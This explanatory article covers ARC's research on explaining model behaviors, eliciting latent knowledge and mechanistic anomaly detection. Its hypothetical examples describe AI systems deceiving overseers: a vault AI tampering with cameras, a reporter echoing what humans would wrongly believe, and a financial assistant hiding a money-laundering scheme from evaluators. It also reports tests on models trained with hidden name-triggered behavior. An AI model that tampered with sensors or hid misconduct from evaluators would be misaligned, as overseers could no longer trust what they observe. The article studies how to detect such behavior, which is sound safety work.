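# Explaining specific model behaviors instead of whole models: ARC's 2022 proposal and what became of it

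## What ARC proposed in 2022

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI. A training process adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs fit the data. Because nobody writes the network's rules by hand, it can be very good at its job while its makers have little idea how it works. Researchers in *mechanistic* interpretability try to work this out from the weights and the activity inside the network. They disagree about how much they need to explain. Some have a whole-model goal, which is to account for all the structure the model has learned, while others have a behavior-level goal, which is to explain why one particular behavior occurs. A behavior here means a specified regularity in the model's outputs over a specified set of inputs.

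In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, a December 2022 post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano argued for the goal of explaining specific model behaviors instead of whole models. Christiano ran ARC at the time. ARC works on what it calls intent alignment, which means training AI systems to be helpful and honest when it is hard to tell what they are "trying" to do. The post is a research plan that grew out of a specific worry about cameras.

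### The camera problem

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the worry with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. An AI operates the vault's many devices. The AI is built around a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record if the AI took those actions. People rate samples of predicted footage. The AI searches many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

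Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the person has to judge them by the camera footage. Footage of a diamond on its pedestal may mean that the diamond is there, but it could also mean that a thief has taken it and left a fake, or that the camera is showing a false image. Making the instruments show a good outcome that has not happened is called sensor tampering. Ratings of footage cannot penalize tampering when the footage looks the same as it would if the diamond were there.

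Christiano and colleagues think adding more cameras is a sensible fix, but they don't want to depend on it. A sophisticated enough plan might defeat all the cameras at once, and they don't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to the 2022 post, Christiano describes how repeated hardening of this kind could make things worse. The systems might work well for a long time and then abruptly and catastrophically disempower humanity.

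Christiano argues in the Alignment Research Center post that if it keeps getting harder to protect people, for instance because hostile AI systems grow more capable, tampering will eventually be more common than real protection among the actions that look good on camera. A powerful search for actions that produce good-looking footage will then tend to find tampering, even if no one intended it.

A predictor that correctly forecasts what a doctored camera will show must have taken the doctoring into account somewhere in its computation. The overseers need to get that information out of the network, a task ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. They might first try training an add-on, the "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, using cases so simple that people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different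 reporters would pass this training. One translates the predictor's internal picture into human terms. The other works out what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that as the answer. The two agree on the easy cases, so training on those cases cannot distinguish them, and wherever the human labelers make mistakes, training favors the second. On a hard case, the second reporter will answer that the diamond is safe whenever the footage would fool a person into thinking so.

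### Three steps, and the one that might fail

By late 2022 ARC had moved almost entirely to another approach, which Christiano sketched in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ARC would take a set of situations in which the diamond really did stay put, find the reason the model predicts a diamond on camera in those situations, and check whether each new prediction arises for the same reason.

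ARC's plan required three things. The first was a formal definition of "explanation". ARC's main candidate was the heuristic argument, which supports an estimate without proving it and which further arguments can overturn. The second was a way to find explanations for the behaviors that matter, specific enough to distinguish between the mechanisms that could produce each behavior. The third was a test of whether a particular instance of a behavior happens *because of* the explanation. ARC calls this task mechanistic anomaly detection.

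Christiano considered all three very difficult. He had at least some intuition that the definition and the test should be possible, and he expected significant progress on them within six months. He had no simple intuitive story for why the second step, finding the explanations, should be feasible, so he named it the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. The Alignment Research Center's companion overview says there is "a good chance" that this step is impossible, whether by ARC's plan or any other.

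The post's running example, which uses people in place of the diamond, shows what makes an explanation "specific enough". In the example, a model often predicts that a smiling human face will appear on camera. It could do this by representing someone standing in front of the lens and computing how light reflects off that person's face. It could also do this by representing someone tampering with the camera so that it displays a picture of a face. An adequate explanation has to fit the first mechanism but not the second. Many true explanations would fit both. For example, a researcher might correctly explain how the last stage of the network turns some internal signal for "face here" into pixels, but that explanation would apply just as well to the tampered camera.

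Christiano then offers what the post calls a caricature, in which a single neuron, one number in the network's internal activity, represents whether a person is in front of the camera. Nearly all of the researcher's work goes into finding this neuron. The researcher then checks that faces appear in the predicted footage when the neuron is on, and that it tends to switch on when one would expect a person to be there. Those two facts provide most of an explanation of why the network predicts faces. The researcher can also tell the two mechanisms apart, because in a tampering case the footage shows a face while the neuron stays off.

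Christiano does not expect any such "human neuron" to exist, but the argument doesn't depend on one. Explaining the behavior and detecting the tampering would both require understanding the same representation of a person's presence, however complicated it is. The network might encode that presence as a direction (a weighted combination of many neurons) or as a complicated nonlinear function of its activity.

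As Christiano states, all of this holds only if the neuron really does capture the presence of a person. The two checks don't establish that on their own. A neuron that represented "a face will appear on the screen" would pass both checks on any data free of tampering, but would stay on when someone tampered with the camera. This is the same problem as with the two reporters. So a lot depends on the demand for specificity, which must require the explanation to reach back through the computation to the person rather than stop at the image of one.

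### Why "relatively unambitious"

Interpretability researchers often want explanations that are small or that a human can understand. ARC requires neither. Its explanations are for an algorithm to use, and Christiano thinks that "find a human-comprehensible explanation" is probably a much higher bar than "find any explanation at all". A more extreme ambition of the period, known by the slogan "just retarget the search", was to locate the part of a model that specifies what it is searching for and write in a different target. Christiano says this would require solving interpretability in a qualitatively different sense. ARC's goal is only to explain why one regularity in a model's behavior occurs, without changing the model's aims.

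Christiano calls the goal relatively unambitious in this sense. If most approaches to interpretability would, if they succeeded, yield the explanation ARC wants, then a proof that no one can feasibly find such explanations would count against those approaches too. ARC's follow-up makes this point for the camera case. If no efficient procedure can recognize tampering, then the overseers can't tell whether a good-looking outcome is real or the result of tampering, regardless of the sense in which they "understand" the model.

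ARC's plan also depends on progress in interpretability, and it doesn't avoid the core problems that researchers in that field are already working on. Christiano hoped to contribute a precise statement of the goal, which might let researchers automate the search for explanations, or at least guide those searching by hand.

"Unambitious" comes with a caveat, though. An explanation that convinces a human reader may not be a valid heuristic argument in the formal sense that ARC needs, and in that case the goal could turn out *more* ambitious than ordinary interpretability. Christiano thought this hard to judge without a better formal definition, and was "tentatively optimistic" that the likely forms of mechanistic interpretability would be enough. The caveat looks like a serious one. A researcher who has found the human neuron and run the two checks can reasonably feel that the behavior is explained.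 A formal argument might also have to account for how often the neuron switches on and how strongly it drives each later stage, and those are details that a human reader happily waves through. ARC's working standards push in the same direction, since the Alignment Research Center is dissatisfied with any algorithm for which it can see a plausible story of eventual failure. The goal is narrow in what it covers and possibly very strict about how well it must be covered. (ARC later gave up the narrowness too: by the time of Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) it wanted to capture all the structure that a model has learned.)

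### What if the second step fails?

Christiano's larger hope was for what the post calls a decisive solution to alignment. That would mean stating robust assumptions about machine learning, proving that a method has certain desirable properties under those assumptions, and arguing convincingly that these properties remove the existing reasons to fear that AI may deliberately disempower humanity. But Christiano thought such solutions made up only a minority of ARC's expected impact, and so spent part of the post on what would remain if nobody could find explanations for arbitrary models.

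The proposal would still be quite useful without an algorithm that finds explanations in the worst case, provided the other two steps worked, which Christiano calls "a big if". ARC might still have algorithms that find explanations in practice, and it would have solved every part of several safety problems except finding the explanations. Interpretability researchers would have a precise goal and a way to measure whether they were meeting it, which they could use to check whether their methods were good enough for the systems in use. Concrete cases in which explanations seem impossible to find would also show where the main difficulty of interpretability lies.

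Christiano therefore expected the search for explanations, including the search for arguments that it is impossible, to take up closer to 30% of ARC's research than 70%. ARC's overview fits that estimate, with about a third of current research going to defining an explanation and another third to using explanations once ARC has them. The search is the riskiest part of the project, and the common advice is to test the riskiest part first. Christiano's defense is that "can you find explanations?" is a far easier question to discuss once one has a better definition of "explanation". That is a reasonable argument for the order of the work, but it means ARC would spend most of its effort on steps whose full value depends on a step that nobody knew how to take.

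A stronger objection, which Christiano raises in the post, is that ARC has merely moved everything hard about alignment into the subproblem of "finding explanations" and then claimed progress on what remains. He replies that the remaining problem would be better defined. Alignment has traditionally looked difficult for philosophical and conceptual reasons, because people struggle even to define what they want from an AI. If ARC can define explanations and put them to use, finding them becomes a well-posed search problem with a clear criterion of success. Christiano argues that this would be progress on part of the difficulty, even if the search then proves intractable.

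The answer rebuts the charge that nothing has been gained, but only if the first step can be completed, and ARC had not completed it. It also doesn't show that the leftover problem is any easier than the original. That problem could be well posed and still take any computer too long to solve, which would leave the diamond unprotected.

Outside skeptics said little publicly about the proposal, and it received little scrutiny on the forum LessWrong. GreaterWrong (2022), an alternative site for reading the forum, lists the post under December 16 with 64 points and three comments. A post from the previous day, on how a method for discovering latent knowledge in language models fits into a broader alignment scheme, drew 39 comments. The low comment count may reflect how technical and preliminary the proposal was more than what readers thought of it.

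Eight months later, in *Formalizing Explanations of Neural Network Behaviors*, a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, Christiano (2023) placed the goal of explaining a particular behavior between two others. The first is that of existing mechanistic interpretability, which usually aims at an informal human understanding of "how a model works". Christiano considers such results hard to evaluate and thinks the approach may not scale. The second is to formally prove what a network does, which Christiano regards as far out of reach in both theory and practice. The 2022 overview suggests why. If a predictor works by something like a detailed simulation of physics, ARC does not expect anyone to prove from the weights that a diamond present at one moment is likely to be present at the next, although it should be possible to explain that pattern in some weaker sense. Christiano suggested that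 explaining a particular behavior might bring safety benefits similar to those of a proof. According to the abstract, the talk would mainly present a research direction and a set of theoretical questions, with results still to come. By then, the six months that Christiano had allowed for significant progress on the definition and the test had passed.

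## What counts as an explanation of a behavior

ARC took its model of an explanation from mathematics, where people often have good reason to believe things they can't prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number between 1 and N is prime with probability of roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the primality of x is unrelated to the primality of x + 2, then both are prime with probability 1/(ln N)², and there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N. This estimate relies on the *presumption of independence*, which means treating two things as unrelated until someone points out a relation between them.

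New arguments can revise the estimate. A prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. A correction can also overturn an estimate. The same reasoning predicts with probability 1 that there are infinitely many prime pairs x and x + 1, until someone notices that one of the two numbers is always even. The probability a heuristic argument gives therefore doesn't include the risk that the argument has missed something.

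### The heuristic estimator

A proof verifier is a program that checks whether a purported proof of a mathematical statement is valid. ARC wants a similar program for heuristic arguments, which it calls a heuristic estimator and writes as G. G(X | π) is the program's best estimate of a quantity X, given an argument π. A person or another algorithm has to supply the arguments, and their quality limits how good the estimate can be.

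*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a sum of 20 digits, the sixth digit after the decimal point of each square root from √101 to √120. Without any arguments, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its average is 4.5 and the estimate for the sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. If G then receives a short calculation showing that the digit for √101 is 5, the estimate should become 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, because the calculation gives no information about the other 19 digits. A second calculation, showing that the digit for √102 is 4, should bring the estimate back to 90. Once G has all 20 calculations, it should return the true sum, 78.

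The first calculation was correct, but it moved the estimate away from the truth. Christiano, Neyman and Xu regard this as unavoidable even for an ideal estimator. However, it means someone could distort the result by choosing which calculations to supply. The digit for √104 is 9, so supplying only that calculation would raise the estimate to 94.5, and selecting more large digits would raise it further.

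For a neural network, the quantity of interest is usually the average loss, which measures how badly the network does at its training task. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Research update*, G without any arguments should return the high loss of a network with random weights. An explanation of the trained network's success is a set of arguments that lowers the estimate to the network's actual loss.

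### Sound arguments and spurious ones

Nobody had such an estimator in 2022. The main open problem that Christiano and colleagues posed was to find one that accepts intuitively sound arguments without also accepting spurious ones. They suggested a test. Take a quantity for which the informal argument is so convincing that a large revision would be major news in number theory or cryptography. Give G a formal version of that argument, then let an adversary add any other arguments they like. The estimate should barely move. (Someone could pass any fixed list of examples by building the answers into G, so ARC planned to keep a private test set.)

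They also listed six properties that a good estimator should have, but knew of no estimator with all six. One is linearity, which means that the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates. Another is respect for proofs, which means that given a proof that X is not negative, no further argument should push the estimate below zero. The simplest method for logic circuits treats the inputs to every gate as independent, and it can fail even on a tiny circuit. In one example with three inputs, it gives a 30/64 chance that the circuit outputs 1. Two of the gates share an input, so they aren't independent, and the true chance is 2/8. ARC's more sophisticated attempt tracks the correlations specified in the arguments, but it often returns "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

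In the 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues tried to narrow the search by also requiring that G not be able to predict its own errors. If the estimate is 90 before G is given the calculation for √101, then G's best guess at its estimate afterward should also be 90. If there were reason to expect a higher estimate afterward, the current one should already be higher. In symbols, G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′), where Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a smaller set drawn from it.

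A programmer could satisfy this appealing requirement with a trick, by having G recognize questions about its own output and apply the rule to them directly. So the researchers tried a version without the self-reference. It requires the errors to average to zero over a known distribution of problems and to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. In one natural problem, computing the best linear combination of simple estimates under this requirement was intractable. In another, the requirement ruled out an estimator that looked sensible. The researchers rejected this version and left the question open.

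### Why ARC wants less than a proof

Formal proof is the obvious alternative, since its standards of validity are already settled. ARC funded a test of this approach. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 copies of a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, each from a different random start. The task was to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and the copies averaged 99.92% accuracy. The researchers wanted to prove a lower bound on that accuracy over all possible inputs, using as short a proof as possible. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound from the network's weights.

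Running the network on all 64⁴ inputs (about 17 million) gives its exact accuracy, but this takes around 2⁴⁷ operations and becomes impractical for larger networks. To use less computation, the researchers worked out how the network operates. It gives more attention to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each step up) and copies the number it attends to. They designed 102 proof strategies, most of which use this understanding in some way.

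One strategy uses the fact that if one of these networks gives the right output on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers in them, it is right on the others too. Checking only the simple sequences takes about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer than checking every sequence, and still guarantees an average of 95.3% accuracy. A shorter proof, at about 2²¹ operations, uses much more of what the researchers had learned about the network, but the guarantee falls to 70.2%. Without one of the tricks they derived from that understanding, it falls to 34.9% for the same number of operations.

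Understanding the network therefore makes proofs shorter. Among proofs of equal length, the bounds were tighter for copies of the network that fitted the researchers' description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations produced by any method, which is a real advance on asking whether an explanation sounds right.

The weakness of proofs is that they must assume the worst about whatever the researchers don't understand. When researchers replace part of the network with a simpler approximation, they have to assume that the leftover errors combine in the most harmful way possible, although in the real network these errors are small and mostly don't build up. When Gross and colleagues separately approximated each of several multiplied matrices in a single-layer network, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude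 larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless.

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* traces ARC's doubts about proofs for large networks to the difficulty of proving a *lack* of structure. Treating the digits of π as random makes it easy to estimate that a tenth of them are zeros, but it is very hard to prove that no hidden pattern changes that fraction. Interpretability researchers often make a similar assumption. If they find that one neuron detecting curves in an image feeds into another, they assume that no "anti-curve" neuron is canceling the signal unless someone points one out, whereas a proof would have to rule out such a neuron.

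Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation for the same small transformer. The explanation approximates the error terms instead of assuming the worst about them, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did. But the proven bounds hold even if the network has structure that nobody has noticed, while a heuristic estimate is safe only if the search for structure was thorough. Losing that guarantee is a serious drawback when a network might have hidden behavior.

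### Counting surprise in bits

Without a proof to check, ARC judges an explanation by surprise accounting, which adds two amounts of surprise. A lower total means a better explanation. The first amount is the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning how many things had to "just work out" for it to hold. The second is how surprising the behavior remains once one accepts the explanation. ARC measures both in bits. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit.

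The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The same inputs feed its top and bottom halves, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

| What the explanation points out | Its own cost | Surprise left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
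| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so each takes one bit to specify. Specifying that the last gate is an OR also takes one bit, because it might have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so once the gate is known, each TRUE takes only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

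The next step is to compare the two halves. Each wire into a gate in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair passes through a NOT gate, and in later layers either both do or neither does. This pattern holds for 15 pairs, and specifying it takes one bit per pair. It makes the two wires entering the final gate slightly more likely to differ (a correlation of −0.125), which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to 78.125%. That increase saves barely enough bits to offset the 15 used to specify the pattern.

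The last pattern makes the earlier ones worth including. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This holds for seven pairs of gates, which adds seven more bits. By De Morgan's laws, which say for instance that "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One half is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR can never output FALSE, and no surprise is left. This explanation is also a proof, although ARC doesn't expect explanations to be proofs in general.

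The method also sensibly addresses an old worry about memorization. If a network has simply stored a list of facts, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of its answers under ARC's accounting, provided that no other explanation has a lower total.

Noticing the OR gate takes exactly one bit only if we imagine that the circuit's designer chose between AND and OR with equal probability. If the designer had picked from all sixteen possible two-input gates, naming the OR would have taken four bits. Jacob Hilton of ARC acknowledged, in reply to a reader, that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. The scores depend on a "reference class" of circuits that might have been there instead, and Hilton called the arbitrariness of that class one obstruction to formalizing the approach. ARC was preparing a paper on the topic, but "the core issue remains unresolved".

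No reasonable reference class would reverse the example's main result, a gap between 23 and 256 bits. But a slightly different class would reverse the order of the middle rows, whose totals differ by less than a tenth of a bit. ARC hopes that an algorithm will find explanations by minimizing this score in many small steps, so such close comparisons would be common.

### Judging a single output

An explanation of the usual behavior is useful for safety only if it can expose an unusual case. The Alignment Research Center's 2024 update sketches how mechanistic anomaly detection would work with a heuristic estimator:

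1. Find a set of arguments Π that explains why the model has a low average loss on its training data.
2. Take a new input on which the model's loss is also low, so that its output looks good.
3. Ask G to estimate the loss on that input, using only Π.
4. If the estimate is low, the usual reasons account for the good result. If it is high, something else produced the result, and the system flags it.

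ARC's example is a financial assistant that normally scores well because it makes good investments. One day it scores well because it has set up a money-laundering scheme that its evaluators fail to notice. An explanation based on good investments would not predict this high score, so the detection system would flag it. Running the model alone would not reveal the scheme, since the score looks fine either way. The talk *Heuristic Arguments* describes the test as checking whether the features that explain the normal successes are *sufficient* to explain this one.

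The word "only" in the third step is important because if Π contained every fact about the network, G could predict any output, including a tampered one, and would never flag anything. Π has to contain just what is needed to explain the training behavior. If an explanation that stops at the image of a face is enough for that, the detector will miss the doctored camera.

### Tests on "quirky" models

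Researchers can try anomaly detection without waiting for heuristic estimators, by applying ordinary statistics to a model's internal activity. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, did this with language models it had trained to answer in two ways. According to its *MAD research update*, a model learns to answer correctly when the prompt begins with "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it begins with "Bob". The rule often gives the right answer, so an observer can't identify prompts that begin with "Bob" by looking for mistakes.

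Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the task harder. In the original design, a detector could succeed just by recognizing the name, so they used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names and tested the detectors on unseen names. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions about arithmetic, geography, science and the sentiment of texts, among other topics. The detectors were trained on easy Alice questions and then had to tell Alice from Bob on hard ones. Detection got worse, or no better, on every dataset but one, which suggests that earlier detectors had relied on the names.

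The researchers scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random Bob example as more anomalous than a random Alice example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Of the detectors given only trusted Alice data, the best averaged 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama.

The detectors did well on arithmetic, where the best score was 1.000 for both models on addition, subtraction and multiplication. On sentiment, the average detector did about as well as guessing, and the best scored 0.760 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The best score for identifying a city's hemisphere was 0.952 on Mistral but 0.583 on Llama. Llama hadn't properly learned Bob's behavior on the hemisphere task, so there was little to detect, but it had learned it for sentiment and the detectors still did poorly. No detector worked across all models and tasks. The top scores also overstate how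 well the method would work in practice, because they come from choosing the best detector and network layer after seeing the results, which someone guarding against an unknown anomaly couldn't do.

More encouragingly, the best detector for Mistral scored 0.860 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, slightly above its 0.836 where they differ. It was therefore detecting something other than wrong answers, as an anomaly detector should, though it is less clear what. Most of the detectors based on internal activity drew nearly the same distinctions, and they did well mainly where Alice and Bob prompts produced plainly separate patterns of activity. Such a detector may be responding to the different context rather than to a different reason for the answer. Johnston and colleagues think these methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses need better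 detectors and better tests.

The detectors measured how statistically unusual the activity was. None of them contained an explanation of why the model normally answers correctly, so this work did not test ARC's own proposal.

### The forecast and the state of things in 2026

Christiano's 2022 forecast allowed six months for significant progress on the definition and the test. Most of the work behind the 2024 paper was done in 2023, and it ended with a formalization that its developers rejected. By late 2024 ARC had mostly turned to modeling the statistics of a network's internal activity. It has since organized its work around the matching sampling principle, a conjecture about the accuracy of mechanistic estimates. ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls the principle a "semi-formalization" of the belief behind its research.

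Michael Winer described both steps in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* in June 2026, speaking for himself and not for the organization. He writes that ARC uses the word "mechanistic" without a clear definition. Its working rule is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. The rule applies to any part of a model as well as the whole, so a researcher may not conclude that two neurons are correlated just because they were correlated on 100 samples.

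In Winer's example, the task is to estimate the average score of the numbers below 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 100 numbers and finds 60 that score +1 and 40 that score −1, for a sum of +20. Ordinary sampling divides by 100 and gives 0.2, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that each unchecked number is as likely to be +1 as −1, so it divides the same +20 by 2³⁰ and gives practically zero. The two methods can use the same data, even randomly chosen data, and differ only in their assumptions about the unchecked numbers. The example makes the idea much clearer, but a rule with good examples still falls short of the formal definition that the 2022 plan called for.

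Anomaly detection had fared worse. Winer writes that nobody has turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and doubts that anyone at ARC can spell out how it would work. The four-step recipe of 2024 requires a working G and a way to limit Π to the relevant facts, and ARC had neither. Many of Winer's colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner", and Winer lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan.

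So the forecast was wrong by years for both steps, partly because ARC's priorities changed. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still believes that explanations will help define training objectives in terms of the *causes* of what people observe. But he reports that ARC has spent little time on this recently, because the fundamental bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all.

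## Whether explanations can be found at an affordable cost

In his 2022 post, Christiano also argues that finding explanations might take a manageable amount of computation. He assumes that ARC has already settled the definition and has a verifier, a program that scores any proposed explanation. An algorithm could then search for a good explanation much as training searches for a good network, by making small changes to a candidate and keeping the ones that raise its score.

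### Searching in parallel with training

Christiano's simplest hope in the Alignment Research Center post was that an explanation contains no more numbers than the model it explains. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, or weights. If the hope held, an explanation of why the words "happy" and "smile" are correlated in its output would contain at most 175 billion numbers. An explanation that long would be useless to a human reader, but an algorithm might still find it.

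If developers had found the model by trying random settings until one worked, they could find an explanation of the same size by the same method in no more time. Real training improves a model in small steps, so the argument must also work step by step. Given a good explanation of the model at one step, updating it for the next must require a change no larger than the one training made to the model. Christiano thought that if this held for a simple search by random small changes, it would very plausibly hold for gradient descent, the method developers use.

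The claim about size is false, though, and Christiano's counterexample is the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, in which a fixed rule updates every cell according to its neighbors. Writing down the rule takes perhaps 200 bits. Yet a correlation between events on a large random grid might exist only because of how one particular pattern of 250 cells behaves. Any explanation has to describe that pattern, which takes more bits than the rule, and there is no limit to how much larger than the rule an explanation could be. A search that adds to the explanation only as much as training adds to the model would never find such an explanation.

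Christiano repaired the argument using the glider, a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally across the grid and so links events in different places. Gliders can produce a large correlation only if they are common, and they are common only because the grid is big enough for them to keep arising by chance. A search that generates random cells with as much computation as the model uses to simulate them will find gliders about as fast as they appear in the model. The explanation is still longer than the rule, but finding it takes no more computation than running the model.

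So the conjecture became that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. Christiano said only that this looked plausible and that ARC had found no clear counterexample. The task may also be harder than the glider case suggests, because a glider affects the grid just by being there, while the search has to distinguish it from everything else that chance produces. A good verifier would let the search do this with little computation, but ARC didn't have one.

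### Primes and impostors

Christiano paired this conjecture with a more basic one, that we can efficiently find a procedure for telling good outcomes from tampered ones (the "tractability of discrimination"). If this is false, overseers couldn't train a reporter to recognize tampering even with perfect labels for every training case, including cases far too complicated for a person to judge, because training couldn't find a procedure for doing so. Christiano thought it would then be wrong to talk of "eliciting" the model's knowledge, since in a deep sense the model wouldn't know that it was tampering.

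It is hard to picture a predictor that correctly forecasts doctored footage but offers no way to tell that footage from the real thing. The best example in the Alignment Research Center's companion post comes from number theory. Fermat's primality test picks a random number a smaller than the number n being tested, then checks whether aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. Every prime passes, and almost every other number fails after a try or two. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which are not prime but pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting one from each of those factors gives 2, 10 and 16, all of which happen to divide 560.

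Suppose someone asks an AI for a large prime with another property, and the AI uses Fermat's test as its definition of "prime". If the property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the AI may well return a Carmichael number. In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to a smiling face on camera, primality to a person in front of the lens, and a Carmichael number to a doctored camera.

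This is not a real counterexample, because better tests exist. The Rabin-Miller test also checks smaller powers. With a = 2, both 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. If 561 were prime, only 1 and −1 could square to 1 modulo 561. Since 67 also does, 561 is not prime.

Christiano worried that a training process that had found Fermat's test might not be able to find a better one with a similar amount of computation. He saw no obvious way to convert Fermat's test into a stronger one automatically, and people knew Fermat's test long before they found stronger ones in the 1970s. He hoped that a stronger test could be written as a small edit to Fermat's, such as an instruction to randomize certain parts of it, and that the edit would take fewer parameters than the original test.

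Christiano put the chance at perhaps 20% that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. That is low for what he called ARC's "plan A". He had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that known efficient procedures couldn't tell apart. But he gave the lack of a counterexample little weight, because the claim covers every possible computation and nobody had stated it precisely enough for others to try to disprove. He planned to work on discrimination first, and thought an argument for it would more likely than not carry over to explanation.

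### The matching sampling principle

ARC's 2025 conjecture, the matching sampling principle, replaced "efficiently" with a number. When sampling uses 1/ε² random inputs to estimate a model's average output, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output, so halving the typical error takes four times as many runs. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center conjectures that for every network architecture there is a heuristic estimator G, and for every setting θ of the parameters an explanation π at most a constant multiple longer than θ, such that for every ε:

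1. G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the model 1/ε² times.
2. G's squared error is, on average, no larger than that of sampling.
3. G is mechanistic.

ARC's first attempt at this statement had an embarrassing loophole, because π could simply contain the answer. To close it, ARC gave the model a second input, the "context" c, and required G to do well on average over random contexts. The explanation is about θ and has to serve for all of them. With x as the ordinary input, the second condition becomes

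E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

A small example illustrates the reasoning behind the conjecture. Suppose a simple heuristic argument gives a 50% chance that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. If the cause is that several gates share inputs, π can include this fact. If instead only the first ten bits matter, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1, π only needs to specify that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and G can check the 1,024 cases itself.

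ARC aims to match sampling in the worst case because it expects the same methods to do far better on models with a lot of structure. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to estimate it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each separately, with about three million runs in all.

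An explanation that exists but that nobody can find is no use, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version. For every training algorithm T there must be an explaining algorithm E that produces π in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. E watches training and builds up the explanation as T builds up the model. If E took exactly as long as T, the cost of producing the model would double, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding catastrophe. (The conjecture itself would also allow a multiple of a thousand.)

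This principle makes the 2022 conjecture more precise. The time needed to find the model became a limit on E, and the time needed to run it became a limit on G. The glider search fits within G's limit, since G may take as long as many runs of the model. The principle also sets a standard for a good enough explanation, which ARC lacked before. But it requires only accurate averages. An estimator could meet that requirement and still be unable to determine whether a particular face on camera belongs to a real person, so progress on the principle doesn't settle whether discrimination is tractable.

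ARC has also dropped the verifier and does not require G to check that π is true. Training might, for example, try many random settings and keep an extraordinarily unlucky one. E would detect this but would have no short proof of it, so G would have to rely on π without checking it. ARC's proposed way of making explanations checkable would multiply G's running time by the length of θ, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible in practice. The 2022 argument started from a verifier that could guide the search. Without one, the case that explanations can be found with a feasible amount of computation depends much more on the idea that E can follow training step by step.

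### Why ARC wants to watch training

Cryptography gives a separate reason to follow a network's training instead of analyzing only its finished weights. As Michael Winer explains in the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling a program so that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond its outputs. A neural network is also a program, so if someone scrambled its weights this way, analyzing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

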